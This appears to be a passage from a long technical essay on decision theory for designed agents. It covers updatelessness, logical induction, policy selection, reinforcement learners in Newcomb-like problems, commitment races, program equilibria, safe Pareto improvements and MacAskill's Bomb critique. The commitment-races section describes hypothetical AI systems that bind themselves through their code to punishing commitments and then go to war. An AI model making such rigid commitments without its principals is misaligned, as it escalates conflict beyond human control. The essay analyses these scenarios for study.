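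The random answers remove the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. A program can also estimate another program's probability of outputting 1 by querying the oracle with different values of p, and ten queries are enough to place that probability within a range of 1/1,024.

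*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies for games. The class includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class their opponents are using. Each player can therefore assign a nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

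A program can approximate such an oracle with answers that eventually get arbitrarily close to the correct ones, but it can never compute how close they are. The result shows that agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but it doesn't give a creator something to run by a deadline. It also doesn't settle how V should treat predictors. In this framework, changing one player's strategy leaves the others' strategies unchanged, so the best reply to a twin in the prisoner's dilemma is still to defect.

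Meulemans and colleagues reach a different result with agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent reasons as EDT does, so it cooperates with its twin. The researchers replace the reflective oracle with a Reflective Universal Inductor, a prediction method that can consistently model worlds containing agents that use the same method. They prove that such an inductor exists, but like the oracle, it is an ideal rather than a practical program.

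These agents still update before they act, so in counterfactual mugging they would normally refuse to pay, as other EDT agents do, even if their beliefs about themselves are consistent. A creator who wants the agent to pay would need to combine self-prediction with a search that evaluates policies using the prior.

Predicting actions and observations together can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider a world in which every observation repeats the agent's last action. A very general predictor that averages over a huge class of patterns can fail to assign this rule a high probability if an adversary chooses the actions. They don't show that an agent would choose such actions on its own, and they find that a standard adjustment to the probabilities restores learning when the environment is deterministic. They regard a version of AIXI based on reflective oracles as an excellent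 approach, but its need for unlimited computing power is a serious limitation.

### The number of policies

Suppose the agent receives k signals, each 0 or 1, and then chooses between two actions. There are 2ᵏ possible observations, so there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ deterministic policies.

| Signals (k) | Possible observations | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
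| 10 | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

With ten signals, a lookup table needs only 1,024 entries, so it is easy to store. But a computer that checked a billion policies a second would need more than 10²⁹¹ years to find the best table by running the loop in q. If the agent acts after each signal instead of only after the last, it has 2,046 situations to plan for, and the number of policies rises to 2²⁰⁴⁶.

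A cleverer search doesn't help unless V has structure. If payoffs can depend on the policy in any way, the creator has to specify a separate value for each of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, and the agent can't be sure it has found the best one until it has checked them all.

Most problems have a lot of structure. When V splits into a separate term for each observation, the agent can wait for its observation and compare two actions. The same approach works when each payoff depends on the agent's responses to only a few observations. Suppose nine of the ten signals describe the room the agent is in, and the tenth shows whether the large box in transparent Newcomb is full. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box in that room, V splits into 512 terms, one for each room. The agent then needs to compare only the four ways of responding to a full and an empty box in its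 own room.

If V doesn't split, the creator can limit the search to a shorter list, such as the policies that short programs can compute. q finds the best policy on the list, and the creator loses the difference between V(π*) and that policy's value. If the search makes random guesses, the creator can store a fixed set of random numbers in the program so that every run finds the same policy.

### What the agent learns by thinking

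An agent can learn something important from computation alone. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin toss with the trillionth decimal digit of √2, and an even digit is the winning side. A creator who hasn't computed the digit gives each side a probability of one half, as with a fair coin, and so wants the agent to pay. If the digit is odd and q works this out while computing V, the policy of paying appears to be worth −$100, so q refuses.

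For a single digit, the creator can prevent this by listing "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as two possible states, each with probability one half, and never having q calculate which is correct. One of these states is logically impossible, but V only needs a payoff for each. The creator can't do this for all of mathematics, because to compute V, q has to work out what predictors will forecast and what each policy will lead to, and some of those calculations may reveal facts the creator wanted q to ignore.

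Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *Embedded Agency* explains that no program can assign probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich set of axioms. If a program starts with imperfect probabilities and updates them on each new proof, they may swing back and forth forever.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, is an early attempt at a better method. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. It sets the prices so that no efficient betting program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor can therefore assign a reasonable probability to a statement long before anyone proves or refutes it.

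But even with a logical inductor, an agent can't plan a response to everything it might learn. Some observations are plannable, meaning the agent can decide in advance how to respond to them. Others are unplanned, including the numbers the agent works out while making its plan, such as how much a reputation for refusing would reduce extortion. These numbers affect what the agent does, but they don't appear in its lookup table.

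The agent could add mathematical results to the table, but each yes-or-no result would double the number of entries. Adding ten results to the ten signals would increase it from 1,024 to 1,048,576. Filling in the larger table would also take more calculations, which would produce further results that the agent hasn't planned for. A more modest aim is for the agent to use unplanned information as long as it never expects to do worse than it would by following a plan that ignored such information.

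### Choosing a policy early

Demski proposes a practical compromise in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent chooses its policy while it still knows little mathematics, and then uses what it learns later to carry the policy out:

1. It runs a logical inductor for a short time and saves the resulting beliefs.
2. It uses these early beliefs to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. Here a policy is a program that takes a later, better-informed set of beliefs as its input and returns an action.
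3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor for longer, gives the new beliefs to the chosen policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

In the example with √2, the agent's early beliefs assign a probability of about one half to the digit being odd, so the agent selects a policy of paying. By the time the predictor asks for the money, the agent may know that the digit is odd, but it pays anyway. The same policy can let the agent use this knowledge wherever ignoring it has no benefit, such as to win a side bet on the digit.

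Policy selection also solves the five-and-ten problem in the long run, because the agent occasionally tries other policies and learns what they lead to. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent takes one box as long as it selects its policy by a calculation short enough for the predictor to follow. Demski also describes a creator who wants flowers planted and runs an agent only after checking that it will plant them. The agent doesn't care about flowers, and planting them leaves it worse off, but never existing would be even worse. It chooses to plant them if it selects its policy before working out that it exists. This solution doesn't work if the agent's initial information already includes facts about itself.

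Whether the agent decides to pay depends on when it chooses. Suppose it takes a minute of thought to work out that games like Nesov's are much more common than games with No-mega, which rewards refusing, and an hour to compute the digit. An agent that chooses within the first minute may still think the two kinds of game are equally likely, in which case it decides to refuse. An agent that chooses after an hour knows the digit and also refuses. Only an agent that chooses between those times decides to pay. If the digit takes just ten seconds to compute, the agent knows it before working out which games are more common, so it won't decide to pay whenever it chooses.

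Demski has no principled way to set the time, and calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". Choosing earlier covers more problems but relies on cruder beliefs. One reader suggested using an even earlier state of belief to decide how to use the early one, but then someone has to choose that earlier state. Another preferred to use human intuitions as a guide to which facts to ignore, and warned that an AI could give up control to beings that people don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

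Policy selection seems to fail on at least one problem, Troll Bridge, no matter when the agent chooses its policy. In this problem, the agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only when exploring, so the bridge would blow up whenever it crossed. A proof would therefore make the claim true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. From then on the agent crosses only when exploring, and each explosion seems to confirm its belief. Demski had not checked the argument in detail but was fairly sure of it. Choosing the policy earlier only postpones the failure, because even the early beliefs will include the proof once the agent has enough computing time.

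### Deferring to a stronger reasoner

Scott Garrabrant argues in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* that ignoring mathematical knowledge is harder than ignoring observations. In the usual models of updatelessness, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing. Its later self reasons no better than its earlier self, so the earlier self can choose a simple policy it understands and have the later self follow it blindly.

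An agent that learns mathematics becomes a better reasoner over time. The early agent can't write down a response to every theorem its later self might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and let that program decide. This hands control to a more powerful agent that the early agent doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI more capable than they are. He argues that one centre of control must stay in charge throughout to avoid conflict between the two selves. That centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to understand, and the powerful later agent has to keep working on the centre's behalf.

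A creator who installs q also relies on output they can't foresee, but they know exactly what q computes, so the earlier proof still guarantees the result. This is like trusting a calculator with a sum too long to do by hand. Garrabrant's argument applies when the policies are programs that decide how to use new mathematical knowledge. V then has to include an estimate of how well each program will reason, which the creator may have no reliable way to make.

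### Training the agent instead

A creator could also try to find the best policy by training the agent, which means placing it in the relevant problems and rewarding it according to the results. This would not require writing V or searching through a list, but Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that a common kind of training can fail to find the best policy even in very simple problems.

Their value-based learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and it corrects its estimates as rewards come in. In their environments, rewards and events can depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. Their example is a self-driving car that learns whether to drive cautiously. If it drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which days those are, caution may look best. But if such cars always drive cautiously, other drivers who know this can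 cut in front of them, and journeys take longer than the experiment suggested.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not what the learner will do on a given occasion. The rewards are as follows.

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward from taking one box | Average reward from taking both | Average reward of the policy |
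|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But whatever policy the learner has, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one. A policy is "ratifiable" if, given that the agent has it, no available action has a higher expected reward than the actions the policy chooses. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable, although always taking both boxes is.

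Bell and colleagues prove that if the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every situation it meets infinitely often. They assume the learner eventually takes the actions it rates highest almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose such a learner settled on taking one box. It would still experiment occasionally, learn that taking both brings 5 more, and switch. It can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which earns it 5 instead of 10.

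The assumption that the estimates are accurate holds for some common algorithms if the learner keeps trying every action. If the learner stops experimenting, it could stay with one box only because it never found out about the alternative. The kind of predictor matters too. If the predictor forecasts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't act unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one, and the learner can discover that taking one box pays better.

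That exception doesn't help when the agent sees something important before it acts. In transparent Newcomb with a slightly unreliable predictor, a learner that keeps experimenting will see full boxes often enough to learn that taking both then pays more, so it can settle only on taking both, as an updating agent would. In counterfactual mugging, the learner loses $100 every time it pays when asked, so it learns to refuse. This kind of training produces an agent that updates, even if the creator would have chosen a policy of paying.

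Sometimes the learner doesn't settle on any policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, has gone to the same one. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city half the time, but a learner that nearly always takes its highest-rated action can't settle on it. Learners that shift more gradually between actions with similar estimated values can do better. In experiments where one city was less dangerous, these learners reliably found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

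Bell and colleagues leave other kinds of reinforcement learning for later work, including policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the standard form of these methods would also move towards taking both boxes, because it makes actions more likely when they earn more under the current policy and ignores how changing the policy changes the rewards.

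A learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies. In the same version of Newcomb's problem, it would find that always taking one box earns 10, doing so half the time earns 7.5, and never doing so earns 5, so it would choose to always take one box. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say it is still unclear whether it is practical. The predictor has to respond to each policy while the learner is trying it out, and the number of policies is again a problem.

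Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does compare whole policies. Where it can't assign probabilities to different models of the world, it picks the policy with the best worst case. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55% and both boxes when it is below, which is the best policy in each case. The agent is given the payoffs and the accuracy, so the result confirms that searching through policies works when someone supplies the model, as in policy substitution, but it doesn't show that training can find the model.

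When the agent updates on an observation that rules out some possibilities, it carries forward the value it would have received in them as a fixed amount. This helps keep its later choices consistent with its original plan. So far the agent can handle only small problems in which actions don't affect later situations.

Planning for the worst case also has a drawback. In one experiment, the higher-reward option of two was sometimes a trap with a small chance of a catastrophic loss. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the cautious agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible total, while an ordinary Bayesian agent with an accurate prior fell 0.4 short. When 99% of worlds had the trap, the two agents did equally well if the Bayesian agent's prior was accurate, but a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to have it did far worse than the cautious one. A creator who trusts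 their own prior would therefore not choose this rule.

An agent's beliefs can also change which policies are ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues study agents that think they might be inside the predictor's simulation. This belief can make the best policy ratifiable, depending on how the agent represents the simulation's effects. In one of their examples, an agent that uses the predictor's response rule directly cannot ratify the best policy, but one that uses a suitably transformed version of the rule can. A learner that only records the reward from each action has no beliefs about the simulation, so its creator would have to build them in.

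## Other parties who respond to the agent's design

The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule, so a creator can work out how it will treat each policy and choose the policy with the highest value. A rival creator isn't bound by a fixed rule and may design their own agent after studying the first one, or at the same time while guessing what the first creator will build. The value of each policy then depends on the rival's choice, which may depend on what the rival expects the first creator to choose.

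### A game of Chicken

In the ordinary version of Chicken, both drivers choose at the same time, unlike in the earlier game, where one driver moved first. The table lists the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a creator builds an agent that always goes straight, and the opponent can see this and picks its best reply. The opponent will lose 1 if it swerves and 10 if it crashes, so it swerves and the agent gains 1. If instead the opponent has committed to going straight, and the model in q takes this as given, q must choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so it swerves. If two creators build agents that always go straight, the agents crash and each side loses 10.

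A creator who can't see what the rival is building has to guess. Suppose each creator can build either an agent that always goes straight or a best-responder, which reads its opponent's program and picks the best reply. Let s be the probability that the rival builds the always-straight agent. Building an always-straight agent is then worth (1 − s) − 10s, or 1 − 11s. Building a best-responder is worth −s, assuming that two best-responders both swerve when they meet. The always-straight agent is therefore better when s is below 1/10. A driver in the original game should go straight under the same condition, with s as the probability that the other driver goes straight, so building agents has only moved the game to an earlier stage.

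If both creators put s at 5%, each expects 0.45 from an always-straight agent and −0.05 from a best-responder. Both build always-straight agents, and both lose 10. This doesn't contradict the proof, because each creator chose the best policy by their own prior. Both priors were badly wrong about the other creator. (Two creators who were sure that they reasoned alike, and who judged their choices as evidence, would both build agents that swerve.)

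### The opponent's program as an observation

Chicken between agents that can read each other's programs is policy-determined only if the opponent's program counts as one of the agent's observations. Suppose a policy were just "swerve" or "go straight". An agent that always goes straight and one that best-responds to its opponent would then have the same policy when facing a swerver, since both go straight. But a rival that reads their programs beforehand will swerve against the first agent, which gains 1, and go straight against the second, which swerves and loses 1. A policy therefore has to include a response to every program the agent might read. The two agents then have different policies, because only the best-responder swerves against an opponent that always goes straight.

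The requirement can still fail if the opponent cares about more than behaviour. Contributors to LessWrong have discussed an agent that has to agree with another party on how to split $10. If the other party is a rock with "$9" written on it, the agent accepts the remaining $1, since refusing won't change the rock. It rejects the same demand from someone who made it hoping the agent would give in. One contributor pointed out that a creator can't profit by building such a rock, because the agent would treat it as the creator's own demand. The natural and manufactured rocks have the same policy, but the agent gives the natural one $9 and the manufactured one slightly less than $5 on average.

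### Counterfactual blackmail

A creator can also gain by building an agent that does not give in to pressure. In the basic version of the virus example from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher reads the finished agent's code and predicts perfectly whether it will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. An agent that would pay loses the $100 million, while one that would refuse never faces the demand, so the creator wants an agent that refuses.

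Refusing can still be the better policy if the researcher sometimes misjudges the agent. If the error rate is e, an agent that pays loses 100(1 − e) million on average and one that refuses loses 150e million, so refusing is better when e is below 40%.

The answer can change if the blackmailer has committed first, for example if the researcher has already installed a program that releases the virus regardless of what the agent would do.

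| Policy | Researcher targets only agents that would pay | Researcher releases the virus regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Refuse | $0 | −$150 million |

If the creator gives probability f to the second kind of researcher, refusing has an expected value of −$150f million, so it is better than paying when f is below 2/3. If the agent can tell the two kinds apart, refusing the first and paying the second seems to do better still, but this gives every blackmailer who learns of the policy a reason to become the second kind. If the agent refuses both, a researcher who foresees this has no reason to commit, though one who has already committed will cost both sides $150 million. The outcome depends on which side treats the other's program as fixed when choosing its own.

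Better prediction doesn't always help an agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so the human writes 9 and trusts it to adjust. The agent foresees this and writes 1. An agent known to write 5 whatever it predicts would give the human a reason to write 5 too, but it would get nothing if the human wrote 9 anyway.

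### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo describes the resulting competition in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, without regard to how they came to face their options. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats. Each agent therefore gains by committing first. An agent counts as second if it takes the other's commitment into account when it chooses, even if it chooses years before the other commits.

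Pressure to commit early leads agents to make commitments while they still know little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. Years later they meet, disagree about which requests are reasonable, and go to war. A delay in seeing each other's commitments can also cause conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done.

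People rarely fight over incompatible commitments like these, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AIs, because an AI can bind itself just by changing its code and its reputation may restrain it less. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he notes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. A creator who installs q may therefore be entering a commitment race.

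Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that being updateless doesn't free an agent from the race to commit first. If an agent lets its action depend on what it learns about an opponent, it can choose the best reply, but the opponent can exploit this. In Chicken, an agent that swerves whenever its opponent goes straight never crashes, but it gives the opponent a reason to go straight. An agent that ignores its opponent can't be exploited this way, but it may crash. An agent's prior determines which policy looks better to it, and agents with different priors can choose policies that clash. Thinking about what the opponent will probably do also gives the agent information, so it may see a reason to commit before thinking much.

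Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his argument concerned which information should affect the agent's actions. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and no rule settles it for every prior. Yudkowsky is right to separate learning from responding, but that separation doesn't prevent the crash between two creators who each put s at 5%.

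Another reader proposed that agents ignore their observations when choosing a policy but update on the results of their own calculations. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, so it would have no reason to commit early. The agent would refuse to pay in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of √2, which the reader was willing to accept. Soto doubted that all other agents would follow this rule and thought some might exploit those that did. He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem, because the opponent becomes more intelligent too, just as improving at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of yourself.

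*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, initially claimed that an agent can resist influence simply by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving only the claim that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Others have suggested a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing the other's commitment, though this could start a new race over the decision to withdraw.

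A creator can also make aggression unprofitable with an agent that only sometimes responds to it by crashing. Suppose an agent swerves against opponents that swerve, but goes straight 10% of the time against one that always goes straight. The always-straight opponent then expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is less than the 0 it would get by swerving. If it goes straight anyway, the agent expects to lose 1.9, compared with 1 if the agent always swerved. This works only if the other creator learns of the policy in time to build a different agent, and it can still lead to conflict if the two creators disagree about what counts as aggression.

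### Giving an agent different goals

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an owner hires a manager to compete with other firms. Thomas Schelling recognised in 1960 that committing to goals other than one's own can bring a strategic advantage. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied this idea to managers' pay and found that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than that output adds to profit.

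Suppose two firms make Q units in total, and each unit sells for 60 − Q more than it costs to make. An owner can offer the manager a visible bonus for each unit and recover the cost by lowering the manager's fixed salary.

| Bonus per unit | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 and 20 | 400 and 400 |
| 15 at the first firm only | 30 and 15 | 450 and 225 |
| 12 at both | 24 and 24 | 288 and 288 |

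The first owner gains from the bonus because the rival's manager expects the first firm to produce more and cuts output in response. But the rival's owner can offer a bonus too. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both firms earn less than they would without bonuses.

Delegation doesn't always hurt the owners. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, owners reward managers for less than the full effect of their decisions on profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation makes firms behave more as if they were colluding when they compete on price, but brings them closer to perfect competition when they compete on quantity.

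The program q can earn the 450 without having goals different from its creator's. If the rival responds to its policy, q commits to producing 30 units because that policy is best by its creator's utility function. A manager who cared only about profit and took the rival's 15 units as given would produce only 22.5 units. But if both firms install programs that commit to 30 units, total output is 60 and neither firm earns anything.

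### Programs that read each other

Two creators can submit programs that read each other before acting, instead of racing to commit. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither creator would gain by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, traces an early example to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. The example, called CliqueBot in the paper, is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two copies of it form an equilibrium. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, each copy gets 2, and a creator who submitted a different program would face defection and get at most 1.

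CliqueBot creates a problem for policy substitution because it responds to its opponent's code. Suppose a differently written program treats every opponent exactly as CliqueBot does. Against CliqueBot, this program cooperates and gets 0, because CliqueBot defects against code that differs from its own. An exact copy of CliqueBot would have got 2, even though it has the same policy.

LaVictoire and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. If there is a proof that they cooperate, they do cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this means that such a proof exists. The same theorem led an agent to take the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided its axioms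 prove only true statements. An embedded optimiser could also cooperate with FairBot, but only if FairBot can prove what the optimiser's search will lead to.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, before it cooperates, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

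Being able to read each other's programs doesn't settle which outcome the players should choose in Chicken. Each driver can limit their loss to 1 by swerving, and programs can support any feasible division in which neither driver loses more than that. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that agreeing on one division may require agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. For example, if both creators expect to win 1 without a deal, neither will accept a deal worth 0.

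### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to agents' instructions that are Pareto improvements however the agents would have played. They call such changes "safe" because the creators don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair.

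In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or not. Raising an army is better whatever the other side does, so both commissions would normally raise one, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the countries forbid their commissions to raise armies but have them treat two conflicting demands as though they would still lead to war.

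| Choices of the commissions | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | Countries' payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that two conflicting demands now bring each country 1 instead of −3. For example, if each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, their demands conflict one time in 16. Avoiding war in those cases raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

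This reasoning assumes that removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't affect how the commissions play, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each country must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's, or the other could keep its army and take the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement if each player's normal result is at least as good as what it could guarantee for itself.

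The two creators in Chicken could use the same method by having their agents choose labels before the cars move. If both agents choose "straight", both cars swerve, and each creator gets 0 instead of −10. The agents must still treat this result as a loss of 10, so each creator has to store in q a utility function that differs from their own. If q used the creator's real payoffs, it would always choose "straight", since that would no longer risk a crash. Both creators would then get 0, even when one of them would otherwise have won 1.

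Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the players can sometimes make such false payoffs unnecessary. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each player −9, two swerves give each 3, and a player who goes straight against a swerver gets 5 while the swerver gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The players agree to choose labels, which determine the actions and payments they then carry out. Under this agreement, every original payoff v becomes v/2 + 2.5. A crash now gives each player −2, two swerves give each 4, and the 5 and 1 become 5 and 3. To produce that last result, the first player goes straight, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3. Nobody does worse in any outcome, and the new game keeps the same strategic structure.

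DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use another approach, "renegotiation", in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each program first computes what the creators' original programs would have done. If the result would have been wasteful, such as a crash, and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with an outcome better for both.

Creators may still hesitate to join such an arrangement, because a rival has a reason to build a more aggressive agent if crashes become harmless. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part. This may be difficult to verify, since it depends on how the agent would have acted in a situation that never arose. The parties might also insist on different safe improvements, leaving them with a new bargaining problem.

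## Whether the agent has reason to follow the policy

The argument for building q depends on what its creator expects before anything happens. By the time q acts, it may know that following the policy will only lose it money, as it does after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging. Someone can therefore accept the proof, agree that the creator should build q, and still hold that q acts irrationally when it pays the $100. The proof compares programs from the creator's position, so it doesn't settle whether paying is rational for q once it has lost the toss.

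### Bomb

The best-known example comes from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. Her error rate was 1 in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

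Under causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT), the agent takes Right and pays the $100. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it takes Left, because if its algorithm returned "Left", the predictor's simulation would have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

An agent like q also takes Left if, in its creator's model, the predictor simulates an agent that sees a bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, and the agent always takes Left when Left is empty. The two remaining policies differ only in what the agent does when it sees the bomb.

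| On seeing the bomb | Nearly always | Once in 10²⁴ | Expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty and costs nothing | The agent burns | D/10²⁴ |
| Take Right | The agent pays $100 | Left is empty and costs nothing | About $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. People accept far larger risks of death for much less than $100 whenever they drive to a shop.

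But the agent has read the note and can see the bomb. MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each action should choose the action with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, and FDT does not. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever is in its evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

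One commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the example also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the real agent's bomb can only be the result of a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, in which case the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, it will stop existing whatever it chooses, and if it is real, Left will kill it, so it should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a real difficulty for humans, who plausibly do have such values, but saw no sense in giving them to an AI. Another reader replied that, before opening their eyes, even the selfish person would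 want to commit to Left. The commenter answered that the person had made no such commitment.

### What to build and what to do

MacAskill traces the dispute to a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which is the standard that makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is the method someone uses to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts. He reads the defenders of FDT as mostly looking for the best decision procedure, then judging acts by whether they conform to it.

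He argues that even as a procedure, FDT is best only in some worlds. If he were choosing a decision theory for his daughter, and she might face boxes filled by a predictor who has since died, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. But if he knew what was in the boxes and she did not, he would hope she followed CDT. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory.

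MacAskill's own proposal is global CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. By this standard, the creator can be right to build q even though q is wrong to take Left. He sees no contradiction, because the best disposition to have can lead to an irrational act.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, makes a similar distinction. In one of its examples, Donald can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and Donald will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, Donald refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because Donald can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its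 lifetime should consider how its dispositions affect the situations it will meet, but regards that as a separate question from what Donald should do. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

Both philosophers deny that the success of one-boxers shows that one-boxing is rational. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, supports this with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if it expects the agent to take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so one-boxers from the original problem leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000.

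For a creator, Newcomb's Revenge is one more policy-determined problem, since the demon responds to what the agent would do in another situation. Suppose the agent will face one of the two games, with perfect predictors, and the creator gives probability r to the Revenge. One-boxing in the original problem is then the better policy if

(1 − r) × $999,000 > r × $1,000,000, that is, r < 0.49975

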